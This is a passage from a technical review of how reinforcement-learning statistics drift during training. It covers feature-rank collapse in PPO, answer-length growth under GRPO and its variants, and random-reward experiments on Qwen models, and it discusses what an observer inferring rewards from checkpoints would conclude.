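Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only one live feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$, the policy starts at even odds in both, and the same action was better than expected in both. With a clipping limit of 1.1, updates from $x$ continue until the action's probability there reaches 0.55, which requires a logit difference of 0.20. The logit difference in $y$ is then three times as large, or 0.60, which gives a probability of 0.65. This is 1.29 times the starting probability, well past the limit, even though clipping has already stopped the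 updates from $y$.

In the real runs, probability ratios went furthest beyond the limits when representations were poorest. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which poor features weaken the clipping and the resulting large changes damage the features further. They limit this causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. Across runs with high rank, they found no significant correlation between rank and how far the ratios exceeded the limits.

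### Attempts to prevent the collapse

To test the connection, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty, called Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), on changes in the pre-activations between the policy that collected a batch and the policy being trained on it. Across 15 runs per game, PFO raised the rank and lowered the pre-activation norm, the number of dead units and the capacity loss. No run collapsed on Phoenix or NameThisGame. But the penalty restricts many aspects of the network at once, so the result doesn't show that the higher rank itself prevented the collapse.

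Another intervention shows that a higher rank isn't always better. When the policy and value networks shared all layers except their outputs, the highest ranks on Phoenix and NameThisGame fell, but the worst runs kept more of their rank and returns improved. On Gravitar, sharing made both rank and performance collapse completely. The suspected reason for the difference was how rarely rewards occur, and hiding 90% of the rewards on Phoenix made sharing harmful there too.

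They also tried resetting the Adam optimiser's running averages after each batch, and separately making one of these averages forget old gradients faster. Both changes raised the rank on Atari but didn't fully prevent the collapse. All these networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers, weight decay or memory, so the findings may not carry over to large language models.

### Does rank fall in language models?

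Feature rank fell in at least one language model trained with reinforcement learning. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured an entropy-based rank of final-token features in the post-training checkpoints of Tülu-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while the model's answers became less diverse.

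This contraction differs from the PPO collapse because the model became better at earning reward. During pretraining, rank fell sharply at first, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, and performance on many tasks also improved during this second fall.

Directions that account for little variance can still matter. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only the 50 largest directions, accuracy dropped to 30.8%. A model could therefore lose important information without much change in a measure that gives most weight to the largest directions.

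*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that rank can fall or stay high when training goes wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, to use simple web pages. Before reinforcement learning, it completed 49.1% of test episodes. At a learning rate of 0.00001, success fell to 33.3% and the effective rank of the late layers fell sharply. At twice that learning rate, success fell to zero, but late-layer rank stayed at or above its starting level. In another experiment, which used tasks the model could already sometimes solve by sampling, success rose by up to 22 points and late-layer rank also rose.

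Restoring the original attention or feed-forward blocks repaired the agent trained at the lower of these two rates, which suggests that the damage was in those blocks. No single group of weights accounted for the complete failure at the higher rate. In the 8-billion-parameter version, rank and skill were no longer correlated.

Changes can also be limited to a few concepts. *Capsule Lens* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems and tracked the features of 18 mathematical concepts at five layers. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%, and most concepts kept nearly the same geometry. A few contracted, most clearly the minute as a unit of time. The study did not measure the rank of the whole feature matrix, so it can't confirm or contradict the Tülu result.

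An experiment with supervised training shows why changes in rank need careful interpretation. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on eight examples. The model's loss on held-out text was 75% higher than in a healthy run, yet its entropy-based rank was 329, compared with 175 in the healthy run. When the learning rate was too high, rank could rise or fall depending on whether Wang subtracted the average features before calculating it. In the original model, which was working normally, one direction at a middle layer accounted for 99.5% of the variance, so the approximate rank at 99% would be 1 there.

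### What an observer could notice

Feature rank can't be determined from behaviour alone, because rescaling adjacent ReLU layers can change the features without changing any action. If each variance share in the example (90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%) belongs to one ReLU unit, doubling the largest feature and halving its outgoing weights changes the shares to 97.3%, 2.2%, 0.4% and 0.1%, so the approximate rank falls from 3 to 2.

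Late in a collapse, the agent acts the same way in every state. To detect this, an observer has to compare action frequencies across situations, and a single trajectory may be too short for that. Identical behaviour doesn't prove that rank is low, though. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO to predict how people choose between gambles. The model came to calculate the expected values of both options and then predict a 50% split for every problem. The most common split in the human data was also 50%, which may have encouraged this answer, and the study did not measure rank.

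Rank can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards. The feature vector of a single state has rank 1, or 0 if all its entries are zero, so adding up the ranks of individual states gives almost no information about the rank of a batch. At most, an inferred reward could favour some behaviour that accompanies the collapse.

Rank also does not move in a consistent direction. It fell in most PPO runs, rose and fell in value-based agents, and varied with the settings in language models. Pre-activation norm rose more consistently in the PPO study, but someone who sees only behaviour cannot observe it either.

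An agent trained to lower its feature rank could do so by ignoring the state, for example by acting at random or always pressing the same button. Neither behavior would resemble a skilled learner's, so while training was going well, an observer could rule out low rank as the learner's goal. After a collapse, however, the learner would look very much like the agent that acts at random.

### When later checkpoints are worse

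A collapse therefore affects reward inference mainly by making the time labels wrong. Suppose performance rises for most of a run, then drops below every earlier level for the last fraction $f$ of the checkpoints. About $2f(1-f)$ of randomly chosen checkpoint pairs contain one from before the drop and one from after it, and time labels rank all of these pairs wrongly. That is 18% of pairs if the collapse covers the last 10% of the run, and 42% if it covers the last 30%.

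T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong labels on Hopper, but those errors came from swapping neighbouring trajectories. After a collapse, ranking by time systematically labels the learner's worst behaviour as its best, so even 15% wrong labels could do more damage. Such a collapse could happen in the kind of environment Brown and colleagues used for their time-ranking test, since PPO agents also collapsed on some of the simulated robots Moalla and colleagues studied.

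The observer would infer a reward equal to the late-to-early log ratio. Suppose the skilled agent chooses the correct one of two actions 90% of the time and the collapsed agent chooses it 50% of the time. The log ratio is $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ for the correct action and $\log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61$ for the wrong one. An agent trained on this reward would choose the wrong action every time, which neither version of the learner did.

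Discarding the checkpoints where actions no longer depend on the state would remove the worst of these errors. But in the PPO runs, variation between states declined gradually as performance fell, so there was no clear point at which to stop trusting the time order.

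## Longer episodes and longer answers

An observer can measure episode length without knowing anything about the learner's network. Length often changes during training. A game agent survives longer as it improves, a maze agent finds the exit in fewer steps, and a language model may start writing longer or shorter answers. Length is also the easiest drifting quantity to turn into a reward.

### A fixed reward for every step

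Suppose the reward network outputs the same number $c$ for every state. The predicted return of an episode with $T$ steps is then

$$G = cT.$$

If every later episode is longer than every earlier one, any positive constant reward $c$ per step ranks every pair correctly. For episodes of 100 and 120 steps, $c = 0.1$ gives a gap of 2 in total predicted reward and a T-REX loss of 0.13, and $c = 0.5$ gives a gap of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005. If later episodes are shorter, a negative $c$ works equally well. In both cases, the network can ignore the states and output a constant.

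Comparing excerpts of equal length rules out this solution. Two excerpts of $L$ steps both have a predicted return of $cL$, so the gap is zero and the loss stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per pair, for any $c$. The robot demonstrations in the time-ranking test all lasted 1,000 steps, so length couldn't have explained those results even if full demonstrations had been compared.

However, equal-length excerpts also leave the constant undetermined. Adding $c$ to every state's reward changes both returns by $cL$ and leaves the gap between them the same, so the labels give no evidence about whether an extra step is worth having. This matters when a new agent trains on the learned reward in a game it can end early. Suppose the agent can either lose at once and get nothing more, or play another 100 steps with an average learned reward of −0.2. Playing on is worth −20, so it does better by losing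 at once. If the network had added 0.3 to every state's reward, playing on would be worth +10, although both versions fit the labels equally well.

Brown and colleagues compared excerpts of equal length except in the racing game Enduro, where short excerpts did not produce an agent that scored any points. For Enduro they compared whole games, keeping one frame in every three to six. Longer games could therefore have had higher predicted returns simply because they were longer. But the T-REX agent averaged 587 points, while agents that received +1 per step in the later D-REX experiments scored zero, so the learned reward must have depended on more than length.

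### Why T-REX preferred long games of Pong

In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins, and the agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. The best demonstration given to T-REX scored −6, and the average was −15.6. The T-REX agent averaged −2.0, but Brown and colleagues report that its learned reward favoured longer games without a clear win or loss.

The scoring rule may explain why longer games looked better. A game that ends with a margin of $d$ points takes $21 + (21 - d) = 42 - d$ points to play, whoever wins. The demonstrations were all losses, so a better score always meant more points played, from about 26 in an average demonstration to 36 in the best. But a 21–0 win takes only 21 points, as few as the worst possible loss, while a loss by 2 takes 40. If points take similar amounts of time, ranking games by length therefore puts the losses in the right order but places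 a close game above a decisive win.

This doesn't explain how the preference got into a reward learned from equal-length excerpts. Brown and colleagues attribute it to overfitting but don't give a more specific cause. One possible cause is their rule that the excerpt from the better game must start at least as late as the one from the worse game. Suppose two games have the same length, the worse game's excerpt starts at a random point, and the better game's starts at a random point after that. On average, the worse game's excerpt starts halfway through and the better game's starts three quarters of the way through. A reward that rises as the game goes on would fit these labels, and an agent could collect more of it by making the game last longer.

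The network would need some visible sign of elapsed time to learn such a reward. In Breakout, bricks disappear as the game goes on, and the frame with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing. In Pong, the researchers had masked the score, and the screen otherwise shows little more than a ball and two paddles. The start-time rule is therefore a less convincing explanation for Pong than for Breakout.

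Another possible cause is the way the researchers passed the reward to PPO. For Atari games, they put the network's output through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An output of −2 becomes 0.12, and an output of 2 becomes 0.88. Every frame therefore adds to the total reward, so longer games get more reward unless their frames are much worse. In most of the games, surviving longer and scoring more go together, but a decisive win in Pong ends the game early. Retraining with random start times, and separately with a constant subtracted from the reward, would help show how much each choice contributed.

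### The growth of answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Answer length became a prominent statistic in language models after DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended only on correct answers and correct formatting. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the average answer grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

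The researchers interpret this growth as the model learning to spend more time thinking. They counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But longer answers would contain more of these words even if the model reflected no more often per page. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar phrases in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning. It also found that the trained model's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they included self-reflection.

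Part of the growth came from a higher limit on answer length. DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. A limit affects learning because an answer that exceeds it earns no reward, even if the reasoning so far is sound. Answers do not always grow to the limit, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that training answers settled at about 9,000 tokens in Light-R1, with a limit of 24,000, and about 5,000 in DAPO, with a limit of 16,000.

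The KL penalty can also affect answer length. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO normally applies the penalty to every token, which may discourage long answers. An observer might mistake the resulting brevity for the learner's own preference.

### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified another cause of growth in answer length, which is how GRPO averages its loss. Each answer has an advantage, which is positive if it scored above the average for its question and negative if it scored below. The usual version of GRPO divides an answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it encourages short ones more.

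The bias is easiest to see at a point where an answer is already certain to be wrong. Suppose the model stops there with probability $q$, for a total length of $S$, and otherwise continues to length $L$. Both choices lead to the same advantage, $-a$. The average push on the logit for stopping, relative to continuing, is

$$q(1-q)\left(-\frac{a}{S} + \frac{a}{L}\right).$$

With $a = 1$, $q = 0.5$, $S = 100$ and $L = 1{,}000$, this is −0.00225, so the model learns to continue. Without the division by length, the two terms would be $-a$ and $+a$, so the push would be zero. If the answer is already certain to be correct, the advantage is positive and the model learns to stop. Whether the model learns to continue or to stop, the loss creates a preference about length that isn't in the reward.

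Whether the shortening of correct answers or the lengthening of wrong ones dominates depends on how often the model is right. If a share $p$ of the answers to a question are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Multiplying each advantage by its share of the answers gives a size of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in both cases, so the total push to shorten correct answers equals the total push to lengthen wrong ones. If the text of an answer contains signs of whether it will be correct, the model can learn the two changes separately. At 25% accuracy, three quarters of its answers are then wrong and get longer, so the average length rises. Above 50%, the average would tend to fall. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes the same dependence, with hard training sets pushing length up until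 the model gets most of its sampled answers right.

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO to remove the bias. It drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew as reward rose in both runs, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. On the test benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation. Answers still grew somewhat without length normalisation, though, and that growth could come from the reward.

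The bias also occurs in PPO implementations. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length either, so it is unclear whether this bias contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A small measurement from early in training in *R²PO* (2026) fits the predicted pattern. On 100 school mathematics problems, the average correct answer was 212 tokens long both before training and after 100 steps of GRPO, while the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. Neither result proves that the loss was responsible, because as a model improves, the questions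 it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may take longer to answer anyway. Comparing answer lengths before and after training on questions the model got wrong both times would remove that effect.

### Runs in which answers get shorter

Changing only the loss can make answers shrink instead of grow. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with GRPO and with GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. With all other settings equal, answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. According to the researchers, answers shrank because GSPO also divides by length and, in practice, its clipping discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the push to shorten correct answers outweighs the push to lengthen wrong ones.

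Changing only the training data can also reverse the direction in which answer length drifts. Under GSPO, answers shrank when the model trained on ViRL39K, a set of visual reasoning questions, but grew when the researchers added 17,000 harder mathematics problems. They suggest that the added problems require more complex reasoning, in which case longer answers would earn more reward.

Their own method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length to cancel the bias in GSPO. Answers became longer and more accurate:

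| Model and method | Average answer length, tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Liu, Yin and colleagues take the faster growth as a sign of greater capability. But LUSPO also changes how much each answer contributes to learning, so the accuracy gain may not come from length. Their vision-language results are mixed. GRPO and LUSPO both produced longer answers than GSPO and averaged 44.0 and 45.6 over six benchmarks, compared with GSPO's 43.6. But GSPO averaged 43.6 both when its answers shrank during training and when the added mathematics problems made them grow.

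Answers to easier tasks may not grow at all. *Rank-R1* (2025) describes models trained to pick the most relevant document for a search query. Their reward rose throughout training, but their answers did not get noticeably longer, perhaps because the task needs little reasoning and the models had already learned to follow instructions. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), the answers of instruction-tuned models became much shorter early in training and then levelled off in length, while accuracy improved.

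Answer length can also depend on label quality. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced some or all of the correct solutions with wrong ones that the model itself had generated. These models wrote answers 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than a model trained on clean data. On AIME problems, the average was 1,343 tokens after clean training, 1,267 with 10% wrong labels, and 932 with only wrong labels. These figures compare models after training, so they don't show that length fell during any of the runs.

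Zhu and Kang interpret the shorter answers as weaker reasoning, but GRPO's length bias could also explain them. GRPO pushes rewarded answers to be short. The model could easily reproduce its own mistakes, and its average training reward was 149% higher with only wrong labels than with clean ones. It may therefore have written less because more of its answers earned a reward for matching wrong labels, whether or not those labels discouraged careful reasoning.

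### Whether the extra length is useful

Some experiments reward length itself, which tests whether writing more is enough to improve a model. In the visual reasoning study, a length reward made answers much longer but left accuracy about the same. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of encouraging longer answers. All of them increased length, and all appeared to harm performance except one, which rewarded reasoning actions instead of length.

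These results are consistent with length sometimes being a by-product of useful work. A model that checks its calculation must write the check down, so rewarding correct answers can make answers longer. Rewarding length encourages padding as much as checks, and padding is easier to produce. The best evidence here that some of the growth is useful is that answers still grew with Dr. GRPO, and that they grew after harder problems were added to the training set. Answers also kept growing under ordinary GRPO after reward gains had slowed, which is the best evidence that some of the growth is useless. None of these studies measures how much of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was useful.

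### Inferring a reward for not stopping

An observer can count steps or tokens without access to the learner, and the count is exactly a sum of per-step rewards, with 1 for each step. Neither coverage nor feature rank has this property. The late-to-early log ratio also picks up length. Suppose a language model ends its answer with probability 1/500 at each token early in training and 1/5,000 later, so the average answer grows from 500 tokens to 5,000. The log ratios are

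$$\log\frac{1 - 1/5{,}000}{1 - 1/500} = +0.0018 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{1/5{,}000}{1/500} = -2.3$$

for each token after which the model continues and for stopping. The observer would infer a small reward for every further token and a large penalty for finishing. An agent trained on this reward would write until it reached the limit, whether the change came from harder problems, the division by length or a higher cap.

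Whether length increases or decreases depends on the task and the algorithm, but runs that share a task and a loss can all drift the same way. Twenty GRPO runs on hard problems might all produce longer answers, which would make the observer more confident in the wrong reward. Pooling runs would help only if some of them used a different loss, such as GSPO, or a different set of problems.

How easy the mistake is to notice depends on what else a long episode requires. In the D-REX experiments, agents rewarded only for survival played some Atari games well enough that the mistake was not obvious, but not Enduro or Seaquest. It would quickly be easy to tell a language model that always wrote to the length limit from one that still finished its answers.

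An observer of language models could apply the idea of equal-length excerpts by pairing early and late answers of similar length to the same question. A constant reward per token would then add nearly the same total to both answers. But if answers have grown much longer, these pairs will match unusually long early answers with unusually short late ones, and the reward inferred from them may not describe the learner's typical behaviour at either stage.

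## Tests with random rewards and irrelevant features

The fifth question in the opening section was whether a statistic still changes when the reward carries no information. Researchers have trained language models with such rewards, and in some runs even accuracy went up.

### A coin toss as the reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO with several rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. The random reward gave each answer 1 or 0 by coin toss. The format reward gave 1 to any answer with something in a box at the end, and the incorrect-label reward gave 1 to any answer that matched a wrong one the model often produced. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each reward.

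| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Incorrect labels | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format only | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when each answer had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward instead of 50%, though the speed varied. At 0.1%, with 16 answers per question and 64 questions per batch, only about one question in each batch has a rewarded answer, and the others produce no update. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

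Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took over 100 steps to benefit from random rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward decided by coin tosses carries no information about correctness. If the tosses are independent of everything else and no training decision uses the answer checker, replacing the checker with any other, even one that marks every right answer wrong, leaves the probabilities of all possible runs unchanged. Accuracy is still a drift statistic in the Qwen model, so an observer who ordered its checkpoints by time would find more right answers in the later ones and wrongly infer that training had rewarded correctness.

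### The habit that grew

Much of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code in its answers more often, which it already did frequently before training. It can't run the code, so it makes up the output. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under the random reward, the share with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

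Shao and colleagues also increased code use directly by making every answer open with a sentence announcing a Python solution. This raised the untrained model's score to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the finding that only some models have a useful coding habit to amplify. With correct rewards, code use jumped early in training, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. Someone comparing the two runs could therefore tell them apart by code use late in training, but not early on.

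The starting score may also understate what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting alone achieves. Shao and colleagues' own appendix supports this concern. When they replaced the usual prompt with meaningless placeholder Latin, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only two points below its score after random-reward training with the usual prompt.

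### Clipping as an explanation

A reward set by coin toss favors no answer on average, so the average update to the policy should be zero, as it was for the two-action learner with an uninformative reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes the average nonzero. They updated the policy eight times on each batch of answers, so by the later updates it already differed from the policy that generated the answers.

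When a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, clipping removes the push from answers with positive advantages but keeps the push from answers with negative ones, so the average push is downward. When the probability falls below 0.8 times its old value, the average push is upward. A token that started at a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so it only gets the upward correction. A token that started at 0.02 is pushed down as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many batches, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write.

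Shao and colleagues tested the idea by disabling clipping in three ways. None gave a reliable improvement, and the average token probability stayed roughly constant instead of rising. But two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third removed clipping from the code and left the number of updates unchanged. Its results varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

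In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

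That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unclipped part averages zero under a random reward, so its size measures noise. A steady correction one seventeenth as large as the noise would equal the accumulated noise after about 290 updates, and these runs had many more. The conflicting training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but results from random rewards vary so much between runs that neither group did enough runs to settle the question.

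### Test questions seen before

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining, and reinforcement learning only made it more likely to give the answers it had memorized. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a measurement in which a Qwen model completed 54.6% of truncated test questions, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

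*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, correct rewards led to lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect ones did not. Shao and colleagues saw something similar with AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. Spurious and other weak rewards changed scores there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and most of the gains seen on AIME 2024 disappeared.

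*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the network by altering its internal signals. It finds evidence that middle layers retrieve these answers and later layers adapt to them. It selects questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treats them as leaked. This assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show, because a model could also start answering a question correctly for other reasons.

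Memorised answers can't explain every gain. Mao and colleagues found large improvements in some random-reward runs on synthetic arithmetic. They also describe a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues that trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards. The model improved when it trained on mathematics, but when it trained on general conversation, it hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another competition benchmark. If random updates merely helped the model recall memorised answers, the subject of the training questions should matter less.

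### Stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because a coin toss misdirects less of their training. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ answers to a question are correct. A correct reward would give those answers a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$, before dividing by the standard deviation. The expected loss from using a coin toss instead, which they call damage, is

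$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if half are correct and about 0.9 if 15 are.

However, the two quantities are equal for every $n$, so the expected advantage remaining for correct answers is zero, however strong the model is. A stronger model loses less because it had less to gain from the correct reward. Because the variance also shrinks when nearly all answers are correct, the formula helps explain why strong models have smoother accuracy curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

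The experiments suggest that stronger models gain more from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training, before unstable updates ruined the run. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. When the training problems came from past AIME papers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved early on. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that leaked questions don't account for the gains, but they also note that the distilled model's base and teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500. Their results show that having seen the test isn't sufficient for a gain, but leave open whether it is necessary.

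### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues varied the learner and its training data independently. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-1124-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on selected, task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and both then trained on each set. The researchers ran 16 pairs of runs for each set of answers, and the two learners in a pair received the same answers and the same random rewards for 500 updates.

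| Who wrote the answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. In the second row, though, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. In the last row, the other 15 gained nearly 12 points on average. The first contrast therefore depends on a single lucky run, while the second is spread across many more runs.

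Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can strengthen a skill the model already has, if the prompt elicits it. They don't identify the mechanism, and they acknowledge that the model may simply learn to express answers more reliably.

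The effect of random rewards also varied widely across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of training. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points at only three checkpoints. An observer would see a convincing rise in skill in learners from one of those three, but might see a decline in learners from another checkpoint.

### Which statistics moved

These studies were mainly about accuracy, so they only partly answer the fifth question. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) adds measurements of code use in Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of task.

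| Study | Statistic | Change under random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Share of answers with code | Rose from 65% to as much as 95.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Average token probability | Rose with clipping, roughly constant without |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Policy entropy | Fell with clipping, rose without |
| *Mirage or Method?* | Code use, first task | Rose from 89.1 to 94.2 |
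| *Mirage or Method?* | Code use, second task | Fell from 57.3 to 48.2 |

Correct rewards lowered code use much further in the last two cases, to 12.4 and 21.7. In that model, a large drop in code use therefore indicated an informative reward, but a small change in either direction did not.

Whether entropy rises or falls depends on clipping and, according to Chen, Li and colleagues' theory, on the starting policy. They predict that with two actions and no clipping, entropy will fall on average if the likelier action's probability is below about 82% and rise if it is higher. Their model divides each update by the action's probability, as the natural policy gradient does, which can make a very certain policy less certain.

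The main results of Shao, Chen, Mao and their colleagues include no curves for KL divergence from the initial policy, coverage, parameter norm, feature rank or answer length. Mao and colleagues list the effect on pass@k as future work. None of the three groups tracks how often answers repeat themselves. But Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen's answers with code tended to be less repetitive, so repetition may well have fallen as code use rose, the opposite of what the two-action calculation might suggest.

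The published figures do put a lower limit on one missing quantity. Grouping answers into those with and without code can only reduce the KL divergence between two policies. If the shares with code in sampled answers went from 65% to 95.6%, the divergence was at least

$$0.956\log\frac{0.956}{0.65} + 0.044\log\frac{0.044}{0.35} = 0.28 \text{ nats}$$

per answer. The true figure could be far higher. This confirms that KL divergence can grow substantially when the reward carries no information, but not that it grows as fast as under a correct reward.

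### Between correct and random

Many real rewards are partly random, because the checker makes mistakes. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the mistakes depend on nothing else, right answers earn more than wrong ones by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

on average. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a checker that reverses every verdict has $J = -1$. Gupta and Joshi report a theoretical analysis which predicts that learning slows in proportion to $J$, turns into aimless drift at zero and collapses below it. Experiments on code generation agreed, although accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same $J$.

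Some models tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict, since $J$ is still 0.4. The pattern of errors also matters. Reversing the rewards for whole groups of answers up to 15% of the time lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

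In Zhu and Kang's experiment, described in the section on length, training only on wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. That is a modest loss given that no label was right, though Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. It is consistent with the small gap between results from correct and incorrect labels in Shao and colleagues' runs.

If $J$ is positive, a noisy reward and a clean one should move the learner in broadly the same direction. An observer who ranks checkpoints by time would infer a similar reward from both runs, and couldn't tell how reliable the checker was.

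### Irrelevant features in reward learning

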